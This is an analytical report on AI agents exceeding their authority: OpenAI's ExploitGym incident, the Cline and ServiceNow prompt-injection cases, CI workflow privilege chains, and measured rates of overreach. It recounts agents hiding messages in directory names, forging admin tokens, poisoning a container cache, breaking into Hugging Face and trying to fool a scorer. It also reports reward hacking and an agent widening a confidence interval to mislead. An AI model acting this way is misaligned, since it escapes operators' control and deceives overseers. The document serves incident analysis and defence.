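The message board returned the same day in a new form. Agents created directories (folders) in the cache and wrote messages in the directory names instead of inside files. Any agent that listed the contents of the cache could read them. According to METR's reconstruction, this began when an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 noticed that it could create directories and made several to test the limits. Seven hours later, it had concluded that its task was impossible and had seen that other agents were using the same server. At about 23:00 UTC, it created a directory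 and used the name to ask for ideas.

OpenAI's chronology puts the first write to this board at 16:01, seven hours before the first message in METR's account. The two times are consistent if OpenAI counted one of the test directories. The server performs the same operation for a test directory and a message, so telling them apart requires reading the agent's reasoning.

About five hours before PHASEONE10841's first message, other agents on the server had begun to communicate by requesting online discussion pages with made-up names. Artifactory then stored these in its cache, which let the agents write messages using only read requests.

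The board in the directory names grew much faster. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. To send a file, an agent encoded it as text and split the text across hundreds or thousands of directory names.

According to METR, creating these directories required only the minimal permission needed to install packages. Using this board was therefore also overreach, even though many of its messages concerned break-ins. The board did not depend on the shared credential that OpenAI had removed two days earlier, and the agents may not have needed any credential. PHASEONE10841 noted in its reasoning that it could browse the server "without auth", and OpenAI describes parts of the cache as readable anonymously. ToolsLib (2026), citing JFrog's release notes, reports that Artifactory's anonymous access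 is off by default. If OpenAI had turned it on, removing the shared credential would have removed an account name from the log without keeping agents off the server.

Clearing the old messages could not undo anything a model had learned from them. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the new board ran on an internal research model trained while the earlier board and internet route existed. Willison dates the start of that training to 11 June.

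OpenAI records that the agents tried and failed to regain administrator access on 9 July. On 13 July they exploited a flaw in how Artifactory processed packages for the Ruby programming language, which let them run code on the server. They then copied the key Artifactory uses to sign access tokens and used it to create an administrator's token.

On 19 July, agents running on a different model found the key material and the code for using it in a part of the cache that anyone could read, and used them to make another administrator token. OpenAI mentions no new flaw in this step, so it resembles using a found password. But the key was there only because of the earlier break-in, in which these agents took no part.

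The next day, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from this research environment.

### The substituted container image

A registry also stores container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. In ExploitGym, an agent had to attack a program that ran in a separate container, called the target. From 9 July, agents tried to replace the target with a version they could defeat.

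The agents first used a leaked credential to publish their own image through an outside account. They then exploited a flaw in Artifactory that made it fetch this image and cache it under the name of a trusted one. A later request for the trusted image could have returned the substitute. This is called cache poisoning, and BeyondMachines describes an earlier flaw in Artifactory, from 2024, that also allowed it.

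The substitution was a break-in with a narrow purpose. OpenAI says the agent wanted its own target to load the image, which would have let it run commands there and complete its task. METR describes a larger effort by many agents to build and maintain such images. Two agents agreed to check a cached image repeatedly and restore it if it disappeared. In another case, after an image disappeared and the agent responsible for it did not respond, a second agent announced a countdown and then uploaded its own copy. Some agents tried to crash their own targets, hoping the replacements would load from the cache.

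OpenAI confirmed that agents published the image and that the substitution in the cache succeeded. It found no evidence that any internal workload then downloaded or ran the substitute, but a workload could have done so without leaving a trace that investigators could find.

How much the finding is worth depends on how likely a download was to leave a trace. Suppose that before searching, investigators put the probability that some workload downloaded the image at *p*, and that if one did, they had a chance *q* of finding a trace. If they find nothing, and false traces are impossible, the probability of a download falls to

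*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

In an example with invented numbers, a starting probability of 20% falls to about 2% if the search would catch 90% of downloads, but only to 11% if it would catch 50%. OpenAI does not say which records it searched or how complete they were, so outsiders cannot estimate *q*.

The flaw put the substitute under a trusted name, so a log of image names alone would show an ordinary download whichever image the server delivered. To tell the two apart, investigators would need a fingerprint calculated from the image's contents, preferably recorded by the machine that ran it. They would also need records covering the whole time a substitute was in the cache, which is harder where agents kept replacing it.

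Records kept on Artifactory are weaker evidence because agents had administrator access there from 13 July. METR saw no agent succeed in deleting or editing a stored message, but thinks that by 19 July agents had enough access to make this feasible.

The agents' behaviour gives some independent support to OpenAI's finding. An agent whose target had loaded the substitute would have had good reason to tell the others, but METR never saw the plan succeed in the messages and transcripts it examined. METR also considers it plausible that the plan could never have worked, because the targets may not have loaded anything from that cache. If OpenAI could show this from its system's configuration, that would be stronger evidence than an unsuccessful search.

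But METR's data cover mainly 7 to 13 July and agents that used the board. An agent that knew nothing about the plan could have received the substitute without realising it. OpenAI's statement also covers only its own workloads, and the agents had put the image in a public outside account. The evidence makes widespread use inside OpenAI unlikely, but it does much less to rule out a single brief download.

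### Messages among package requests

Package installations, messages and relayed web requests all reached Artifactory over the same web protocol and, in May and June, under the same shared credential. An investigator cannot separate them by looking for refused requests or an unfamiliar account. They differ mostly in the content of each request, such as the name of a new directory or the address to fetch. Blocking the server would have stopped legitimate installations along with the messages.

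On 20 July, OpenAI copied the part of the cache that held the main board. The copy contained about 20 million entries, of which roughly 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. METR estimates that less than 5% of the rest came from legitimate use of the registry and that over 90% related to cheating on cyber tasks, often through attempts to reach outside addresses. These proportions are rough because they come from a sample selected by an AI model and from an initial inspection. Still, they suggest that by July this server had too little normal traffic to provide a good baseline for spotting misuse.

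METR could pick out the messages largely because agents started each directory name with "zz", which put it at the top of the reverse-alphabetical listing that they usually read. OpenAI searched for the same prefix to find the transcripts of agents that had used the board. That search could miss agents that communicated by other means. OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory in this period went through the main board. METR finds this estimate consistent with what it saw but did not check it carefully.

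Finding a message still does not show which agent wrote it. Agents chose their own names, and anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted as another and set off an action by doing so. Some agents then began to add cryptographic signatures, which let readers check that messages under one name came from the holder of the same key. Investigators face the same attribution problem when agents share a credential.

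METR counted only 429 signed messages, from at least 19 agents, out of about 63,000 messages that were not files. To find out which agents wrote the rest, METR had to search the transcripts for the action that created each directory. This worked well enough on a random sample of 100 messages for METR to conclude that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity from 7 to 13 July. METR could not check the May and June boards this way because it saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.

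## How workflow permissions let one agent's action trigger others

When an agent asked OpenAI's registry proxy for a package, the proxy used its own internet access to fetch it. A workflow also acts with its own access, which may include far more than the internet, such as a deployment key. An agent that can start a workflow, or change what it runs, can therefore cause actions that the agent's own credentials would not allow.

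### How a build-and-test workflow runs

Programmers rarely edit the live version of a program. They make a change on a branch, a separate line of the code, and open a pull request to have it merged into the main branch. A workflow usually tests the change first, in roughly these steps:

1. An event triggers the workflow. This may be a new pull request, a merge, a set time of night or even a stranger's bug report.
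2. The code host starts a temporary machine, called a runner, and copies the code to it. For a pull request, this includes the proposed change.
3. The host gives the runner a token. The workflow's configuration determines what the token permits, so a person with few rights can start a workflow with many.
4. The runner also receives any secrets the workflow needs, such as a database password or a publishing key.
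5. The runner installs components, often from a cache of files that earlier runs saved. It then builds the program and runs the tests.
6. The host posts the result, usually under the name of the workflow or a service account, and discards the runner.

Tests and installed components are both code, so anyone who can edit the tests or choose which components the runner installs can run code of their choice with the workflow's permissions, and can often read its secrets.

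### From a proposed change to the deployment key

Suppose each repository at the invented firm has two workflows:

| | Test workflow | Deployment workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Starts when | somebody opens a pull request | a change reaches the main branch |
| May | read the code and post a result | replace the program in live service |
| Secrets | password for a test database | deployment key |
| Name on the result | test-runner | release-service |

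The firm also has a rule that merges component updates automatically if the tests pass, because staff were tired of approving dozens a day. The update agent finds a new version of a component, edits the list and opens a pull request. The tests pass, the rule merges the change, and the merge starts the deployment workflow, which uses the deployment key to release the change to customers.

The agent never received that key, and the firm may be happy with the outcome in the agent's 40 repositories. But the same chain would run if the agent edited one of the other 160, or rewrote a login page while updating the component list.

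In this chain, the agent triggers one use of the key, to run the steps written in the deployment workflow. The danger would be greater if the test workflow also held the key, perhaps because somebody had added a step that posts a preview of each proposed change online. The proposed code would then run on the same machine as the key before any merge, and could copy the key. A copied key may work from anywhere until somebody revokes it.

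An administrator can work out how far such chains extend by first listing the actions that the agent's own credentials allow. The administrator then adds the actions permitted to every workflow that a listed action can start, or whose code or saved files a listed action can change, and repeats this step until it adds nothing new. At the invented firm, the first round adds the test workflow's permissions and the merge rule's power to merge, and the second adds the deployment workflow's permissions and key.

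The result is an upper limit on what Parkinson and colleagues call effective authority, because a workflow normally performs only its written steps. An agent could realistically reach that limit if it can choose the code that the workflow runs. Saved files matter as well as triggers, as a case from early 2026 illustrates.

### The Cline release of February 2026

On 21 December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, added a workflow in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude read each new issue and wrote a first response. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of what followed, any GitHub user could start this workflow by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands on the runner.

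The workflow's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. The security researcher Adnan Khan notes in *Clinejection* that the only secret directly exposed to it was the key for using Claude. But the workflow shared a cache with another workflow, which published a test version of Cline every night. The nightly workflow held credentials for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, and for two marketplaces that distribute extensions for code editors. Someone who took control of the issue agent through a prompt injection could therefore use the cache to influence the nightly workflow, although the agent had no permission to start it.

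Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but this offered less protection than it seemed to because the nightly credentials could also publish production releases. Khan explains that the two marketplaces tie a credential to the publisher, not to a single extension. npm can tie a credential to a single package, but Cline used the same package for its nightly and production releases.

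The main events of 2026 were:

- **1 January:** Khan reported the weakness privately. He tried to reach Cline again on 8 and 18 January and 7 February, and got nothing back beyond a ticket number.
- **31 January to 3 February:** The nightly workflow failed several times in an unusual way.
- **9 February:** Khan published his findings. Within 30 minutes Cline removed the vulnerable workflows and began to replace its credentials. It deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.
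- **10 February:** An anonymous sender told Khan that they had working credentials for npm and one of the marketplaces. He passed this on to Cline.
- **11 February:** Cline replied that it had revoked every old token and found no unauthorised release.
- **17 February:** At 3:26 am Pacific time, somebody used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Cline released a corrected version at 11:23 am and revoked the token.

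Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that Cline's users had not asked for. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before the correction, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of people affected may have been smaller. The incident could have been far worse, because the exposed marketplace credentials gave access to an extension with millions of users.

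Cline had checked its work on 9 February by looking at npm's token management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens. The page did not list the exposed token. Cline now tests whether the old credential itself still works.

Someone used the exposed token to publish the rogue version 2.3.0. The issue agent probably played a part in exposing that token, but this is an inference, based partly on the fact that neither account mentions another route. Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done with the agent, but does not identify a run in which it followed planted text. Khan recognised traces in the failed nightly runs that matched a tool he had published himself, and concluded that somebody had apparently tampered with the cache. He calls the issue workflow "the most obvious path" to it but says that the starting point is unclear. He also only presumes that the person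 behind the release of 17 February exploited the same weakness.

If the agent did follow planted text, its commands count as overreach, because it used permission Cline had given it in a way Cline did not intend. The release itself does not count as overreach, because an outsider published it with a token that nobody had issued to them.

Cline's later audit also gives stronger assurance about its npm packages than about its marketplace extensions. For npm, the team downloaded every package published in the original period of exposure and compared its files with the source code. For the extensions, Rizwan reports only that each version matched a tag in the repository and a genuine run of a publishing workflow. That check would catch a version that an outsider had published with a stolen token, but not one that a genuine nightly run had built from tampered files, which was the weakness Khan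 had reported. Neither Khan nor Cline found a tampered extension, but comparing the files would have provided better evidence.

### The draft change at Hugging Face

OpenAI reports that on 13 July 2026, during the break-in at Hugging Face, its agents used a key they had obtained earlier in the intrusion to modify a private Hugging Face repository and open a draft pull request, a proposed change marked as unfinished. This triggered the repository's workflow, which ran a network beacon, a small signal telling an outside party that code is running. The pull request was later closed and the branch deleted, with no merge, release or deployment.

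Many companies rely on a person to review code before it is merged. Here that review would have come too late, because the workflow ran the agents' code while it was still a draft. The change was not merged, which is good evidence that it did not enter Hugging Face's products but does not show what the workflow's runner could access. OpenAI does not report which secrets the workflow held.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises Hugging Face's own account, published on 27 July. It says that the access came from a compromised GitHub App, an identity that software uses on GitHub, with permission to write code and pull requests. This was part of a break-in and not overreach, since nobody had issued that access to the agents. The workflow, however, needed no flaw to start. It responded to a pull request as its configuration required.

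The two companies' accounts appear to conflict. According to noze, Hugging Face's review confirmed the write access but found no unauthorised commits (saved changes), branches or workflow changes, while OpenAI describes a modified repository and a deleted branch. They could both be true if the review covered only what remained after the deletion, or only code that could reach users. The noze summary may also have left out a qualification. In any case, an investigator who looked only at the repository's current branches would not find the change that started the workflow.

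### When one agent asks another

Agents can also use one another's access, as Arrakis Security found in some of its customers' systems. At the invented firm, the update agent might ask a release agent to publish a corrected version. The release agent would use the deployment key, and might have no way to check whether a person wanted the release.

Tests on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal work, show that delegation can be risky even when the second agent has no stronger credentials than the first. In November 2025 AppOmni, a company that secures business software, described how ServiceNow's Now Assist agents find one another. By default, agents deployed to the same chat channel join one team and are discoverable. When a task calls for another agent, a background component that administrators may not know about looks for a suitable one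 on the team.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He also created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's. This user opened a ticket with instructions hidden in its description.

When the administrator asked the categorising agent to deal with that ticket, it followed the instructions and recruited the records agent. The records agent read a confidential ticket and copied its contents into the low-ranking user's ticket, where the user could see them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to send data out by email.

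By default, Now Assist agents act with the rights of the person who started the conversation. The records agent could read the confidential ticket because the administrator could, and the hidden instructions let someone without those rights benefit from them. This is an example of Hardy's confused deputy problem, but with two deputies instead of one.

AppOmni reported the behaviour to ServiceNow, which confirmed that it was intended and updated its documentation. Costello did not dispute this, and said in The Hacker News (2025) that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI", attributing it to default settings. ServiceNow has a point, because a company can change those settings and every action was within the administrator's rights. But behaviour that the software maker intended may still be well outside what the operator intended, as when an administrator asks an agent to categorise a ticket and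 it copies a different one.

These tests used a system that Costello had configured, so they show that the route works but not that anyone has used it against a company. That month, AppOmni (2025) announced a product to monitor ServiceNow agents, so it has a commercial interest in the risk.

### How the original instruction drops out of the record

Suppose customers of the invented firm report that its billing program is giving wrong totals. The deployment log shows that release-service installed a new version at 02:14. To find out why, an investigator has to work backwards:

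1. The deployment run leads to the merge that triggered it.
2. The merge leads to a pull request, but to no human reviewer, because a rule approved it.
3. The pull request leads to the service account that the agent shares with two other automations.
4. If the agent opened it, the investigator must find the right run among many.
5. That run's transcript contains the instruction, if the firm kept it.

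Each link in the chain of triggered actions may be in a different system, and the runner that did the work no longer exists. The deployment log is accurate, but the only name in it is that of a program that ran as configured.

A link between workflows through saved files is harder to follow because investigators cannot trace it through triggers. Cline's nightly workflow started on a schedule, so the trigger for a suspicious run would not have pointed to the issue workflow. Investigators would need to know which earlier run had written the files that the nightly run reused.

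Cline has since closed part of this gap. Each npm release now carries a cryptographic statement linking it to the workflow run and source code version that produced it, and Cline no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens. A release made with a stolen token would stand out because it would lack a valid statement. But the statement traces a release back only to the workflow run, so if an agent's action had influenced that run, the release would still carry a genuine statement.

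When one agent delegates to another, the name in the log depends on whose authority the second agent uses. If it has its own credentials, the entry shows the second agent. If it borrows the user's rights, as in ServiceNow's default, the entry may show the user. In Costello's test, an investigator might see an administrator reading one ticket and updating another, which is routine work. The cause was text in a ticket that somebody else had written. AppOmni advises companies to compare the task an agent first received with the tools that it and its helper agents used. This should work well for a narrow task such as categorising a ticket, provided the company can link the agents' conversations to its log entries.

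### Separate approval for privileged steps

A company can interrupt these chains by requiring a person to approve any step that uses stronger permissions. InfoQ's *Inkitt Builds a One-Shot PR Creator with Resumable Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes how the online fiction platform Inkitt does this. Its agent drafts pull requests for small, low-risk code changes, and a person must review and approve each change before it can be merged.

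The Hugging Face case shows that review before a merge does not protect a workflow's secrets if a draft can start the workflow. Such a workflow should require approval before it runs or hold no important secrets. Approval also protects only the release process that requires it. Cline required approval for production releases, but the credentials for nightly releases could be used to bypass it. Khan recommended separate package names and credentials for nightly releases, so that a leaked nightly credential could not be used to publish to ordinary users.

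GitHub now offers a similar separation for agents. Its Agentic Workflows give an agent read-only access by default and leave changes to separate jobs with their own permissions, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). These protections do not cover workflows where a company grants write permission directly or adds its own jobs. At the invented firm, this separation would help only if someone also removed the shared account's direct access to 200 repositories.

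How much approval slows the work depends mainly on how many steps need it. As an invented example, suppose the update agent prepares 30 updates a day and makes 12 tool calls for each. If a person spends 30 seconds approving every call, approval takes three hours a day. Approving only the 30 deployments, at three minutes each, takes an hour and a half. Approving one combined deployment might take 20 minutes, but some updates would then wait almost a day, which is a real disadvantage when an update fixes a security flaw.

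Requiring approval for every call would probably be the worst choice for safety too, because people readily accept routine prompts. AppOmni recommends requiring it only for privileged tools, such as those that change records or send email. With an approval prompt, the administrator in Costello's test could have noticed that a request to categorise one ticket had led to a request to read another.

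Khan advised Cline to stop using saved files in workflows with publishing credentials, and estimated that this would add a few minutes to each build. Cline followed the advice and also removed its AI issue workflows entirely. It says that any replacement will have read-only access and no ability to run commands. Removing the workflows is the bigger sacrifice, because the maintainers lose the help they had wanted from the agent.

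A second model can do some of the reviewing without the wait for a person. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, an optional mode has another model examine tool calls that need elevated permissions and block risky ones or ask the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records of the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI gives no figure for how often the reviewer stops legitimate work, which would largely determine how much it slows the agent down. The reviewer also examines only the calls the agent makes, not the automated steps that follow. It could therefore approve a harmless-looking edit to a component list that a merge rule and a deployment workflow will act on.

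## Why agents go beyond their task, and how often it has been measured

OpenAI attributes the July events to three conditions that happened to coincide: some tasks had no solution, the models kept working for a very long time, and agents received messages from one another. It also found that earlier training had rewarded similar behaviour. Some evidence supports each of these causes, but nearly all of it comes from tests of hacking ability, so the published rates are hard to apply to a company's own agents.

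### Blocked and impossible tasks

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must use the specified vulnerability to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the attack worked. In some tasks the vulnerability does not allow this. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

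Time probably explains part of that gap, because an agent that solves its task stops, while one that cannot solve it keeps running and has longer to find the board. An unsolved task may also still have been solvable. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that the intended vulnerability is useless against 30–40% of the target programs. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 22%, unless models got some flags by another route or the estimate is too high.

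The tool-choice experiment in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* points the same way, since models took excess privilege more often after weaker tools had failed.

But agents can exceed their task even when nothing blocks them from completing it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had targeted real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a misconfigured prompt in some runs led the agent to wrongly believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. In other runs, agents went outside those limits even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task within them.

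### Training that rewarded results

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. If the grader checks only the result, an unintended route to that result scores as high as the intended one. Researchers call the use of such routes reward hacking.

OpenAI found examples when it reviewed past training. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It exploited a flaw to reach the library's files and copied the original into its answer. Another had to publish a post on a local social media site with a particular update time, which the interface had no setting for. The agent discovered that its browser ran with administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time directly. Both agents earned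 the reward. The first case was a break-in, while the second is closer to overreach because the administrator rights came with a tool that OpenAI had supplied.

The review also found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that probing of infrastructure increased during one of them. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but more serious ones, such as those passing on data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this came from training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents helped.

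These trends fit the explanation, though a stronger test would be to train a second model without the faulty tasks and compare the two. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the explanation rests on OpenAI's own review.

The remedy is also unclear, because most of the cheating was looking up answers on public websites or in a project's code history, and OpenAI notes that people often want an agent to find such shortcuts. Somebody would have to define each task's intended scope before a grader could tell which shortcuts were allowed.

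### Long runs

OpenAI says its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task and often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they kept working. Participation in the message board rose with reasoning effort, a setting for how much text a model may generate while it works. Some of these settings were far higher than those OpenAI offers in its products.

Earlier in the year, METR had found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that require eight hours or more, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a summary of a METR report.

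Longer runs would contain more overreach even if the risk per hour never rose. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a constant 1% chance per hour of stepping outside its task. The chance that it does so at least once in *t* hours is 1 − 0.99^*t*, which is 1% for one hour and 21% for 24. Whether the hourly risk is constant or rises matters to an operator. If it rises when an agent gets stuck, stopping any run that has made no progress should help a good deal, but if it is constant, replacing one long run with many short ones with the same total hours would not reduce the overall risk.

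### Messages from other agents

The best evidence on how agents influenced one another comes from the METR and Redwood Research investigation. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the main board's messages and files. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the material dated from 7 July onwards.

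METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where the text notes this. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting.

A bigger weakness is that the researchers could not read most of the material, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors, which the researchers sometimes took a while to notice, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. METR's counts are therefore approximate, and its descriptions of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable.

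OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. About 1,200 of them used the main board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Assuming a total of at least 20,000 agents, at most about 6% used the board and 3.5% took part in the attack.

The share was far higher among agents already on the board. Of 533 that had been there for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. Participation was about 20% until one agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, then climbed quickly.

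That jump followed both a technical discovery and an example, so imitation may not explain all of it. About 95% of the attackers also ran on the same research model. When hundreds of copies of one model make the same choice in the same situation, that is much weaker evidence than hundreds of independent decisions.

Messages led some agents to do things that their own tasks cannot explain. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little of their working budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that might help the rest but risked ruining the recruited agents' own tasks. An agent interested only in its own reward would have had little reason to agree. METR describes a general inclination to help "peers", which one researcher suggested might come from training in collaboration.

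An agent can exceed its scope without working with other agents. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, each involved a single instance, in sessions with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

### What the agents sought from Hugging Face

OpenAI says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face seemed aimed mainly at understanding how ExploitGym's scorer worked, and much less at stealing answers.

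Within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could already produce correct answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check each transcript to confirm that the agent had used the intended vulnerability. They hoped to use records of other ExploitGym runs, stored on Hugging Face, to learn how this check worked and how to fool it.

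As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Their mistaken belief about supervision seems to have led them into a much larger break-in than their goal required.

The two accounts may describe different agents or different days. METR's account of the attack itself is more convincing, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible and that there was therefore no legitimate solution to steal. However, that account depends on reasoning that AI agents selected and summarised. The difference matters to investigators because a search for stolen answer files would miss agents that were looking for information about the scorer.

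### Limits that nobody stated

The agents that carried out the July attack understood the rules. ExploitGym's instructions allowed them to exploit only the intended vulnerability, and they discussed this restriction at length while looking for ways around it. METR also found that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

In other tests, the limits on the agents were less clear. According to OpenAI, which supplied one of the models, AISI's prompt listed the simulated networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not. It included no rules on how they could use the internet. noze reports that none of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic says the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

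Those models may have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. AISI cannot yet say when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. Setting clear limits takes little effort and would make it easier to tell afterwards whether an agent misunderstood its scope or disregarded it, even though the ExploitGym agents ignored the limits they were given.

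### Rates from tests

AISI's July test provides the most useful count of overreach. The agents had to break into simulated networks and retrieve protected data. AISI gave them open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters against dangerous hacking activity. Seven models made 122 runs in total.

In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The most serious were part of one agent's attempt to slip harmful code into an open-source project. The agent invented several online identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions. No agent broke out of the test environment, and AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so the agents were largely misusing access they already had.

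Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 would be about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but they were not, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

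AISI also measured cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, which it defined as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model AISI tested attempted to cheat at least sometimes, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

In September AISI published results from simulations that tested whether agents would carry out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with a component that other people's software relies on. The agents could not harm anyone in these simulations. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

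OpenAI's own figures put the two models in the opposite order. At Astra's launch, OpenAI said that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to the security company Socket in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, live internet, July | any unsanctioned action | 3% of runs | – |
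| AISI, as told by Axios | attempted cheating | 12.6% of tests | – |
| AISI, simulation, September | completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| OpenAI, as told by Socket | going beyond the authorised target | 48% of the time | 0% of the time |

Sol's rate varies sixteenfold across these tests. The simulation also counted completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness, so Astra would have the higher figure if Sol tried just as often but failed more. OpenAI's 0% likewise doesn't prove that Astra stays within its limits, since Astra often exceeded them in AISI's simulation.

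### What production safeguards change

Critics can fairly object that these tests removed safeguards present in the products customers use, and that several gave agents tasks with no honest solution. AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, and says the models are not commercially available in the configurations it tested. Such tests are meant to find the most a model can do, so they are weak evidence of what it usually does.

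OpenAI ran ExploitGym tasks with the software and standing instructions it uses for its Codex coding product, and compared the results with those from the lighter instructions it gives research models. In preliminary experiments, the Codex setup could reduce the models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of the baseline.

This is a large reduction, but OpenAI's result can't be turned into an absolute rate without the baseline. If agents broke into infrastructure in a hypothetical 30% of runs under the lighter instructions, they would do so in fewer than 0.3% under the production set-up, which could still mean up to 30 cases in 10,000 runs. The phrase "can fall" also suggests that the reduction was smaller in some conditions.

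The measure covers break-ins, which are only part of the problem. Cyber classifiers are designed to detect dangerous hacking, and editing the wrong repository with a valid credential doesn't resemble hacking. Production instructions to stay within bounds might help prevent such edits, but OpenAI did not test this in its experiment.

The objection about impossible tasks is weaker, because ordinary work often involves expired logins, dead links and missing files. In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task. A person at the keyboard can often fix such a problem when the agent asks, but an agent working overnight may have nobody to ask.

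### Evidence closer to ordinary work

The borrowed-token cases inside Anthropic and Lim and Neo's simulated coding sessions are more relevant to most companies than ExploitGym because they involved no hacking task. But Anthropic doesn't report a rate, and Lim and Neo's rate of 1% to 6% covers only the temptation to use a colleague's credential.

OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and says that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. It also tested the models in realistic browsing and office environments, and reports that Astra was significantly less likely to take harmful steps such as unauthorised transactions or excessive access. These settings resemble a company's work far more closely, but a company cannot learn from a comparison between two models how often either will overreach.

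METR's earlier report also analysed 44 misalignment incidents, in which an agent acted against what people wanted from it. According to URIBurner, about 25 involved deception, and 5 of those included actions that could fool users even on closer review. In one example, from an Anthropic system card, an agent that had cheated on a task widened a confidence interval to make the solution look plausible.

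The collection shows what such incidents look like, and it suggests that an agent's own account of its work needs checking. It can't be used to calculate how often they happen, because nobody knows how many runs produced the 44 cases. More than half of the cases involve deception, but that share may not hold for all such incidents, because people may be more inclined to report the deceptive ones.

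### Why no rate for companies follows

Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how much the measured rate depends on the number of runs searched. Its first scan covered 141,006 runs and missed one of the four incidents, according to noze. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A filter flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. Anthropic says the wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

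Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but that figure doesn't measure how often agents overreach. The filter would have missed an agent that misused an internal system without contacting an outside address, and the severity threshold excluded minor cases. The 481 million total also gives a short, harmless task the same weight as a 34-hour attempt to break into something.

How often a company's agents overreach depends on the situations they encounter. If *w* is the share of runs in which a given situation arises and *r* is the rate of overreach in that situation, the overall rate is the sum of *w* × *r* over all situations. Published tests estimate *r* for a few extreme situations and one or two ordinary ones, but they can't give *w*, which varies from company to company.

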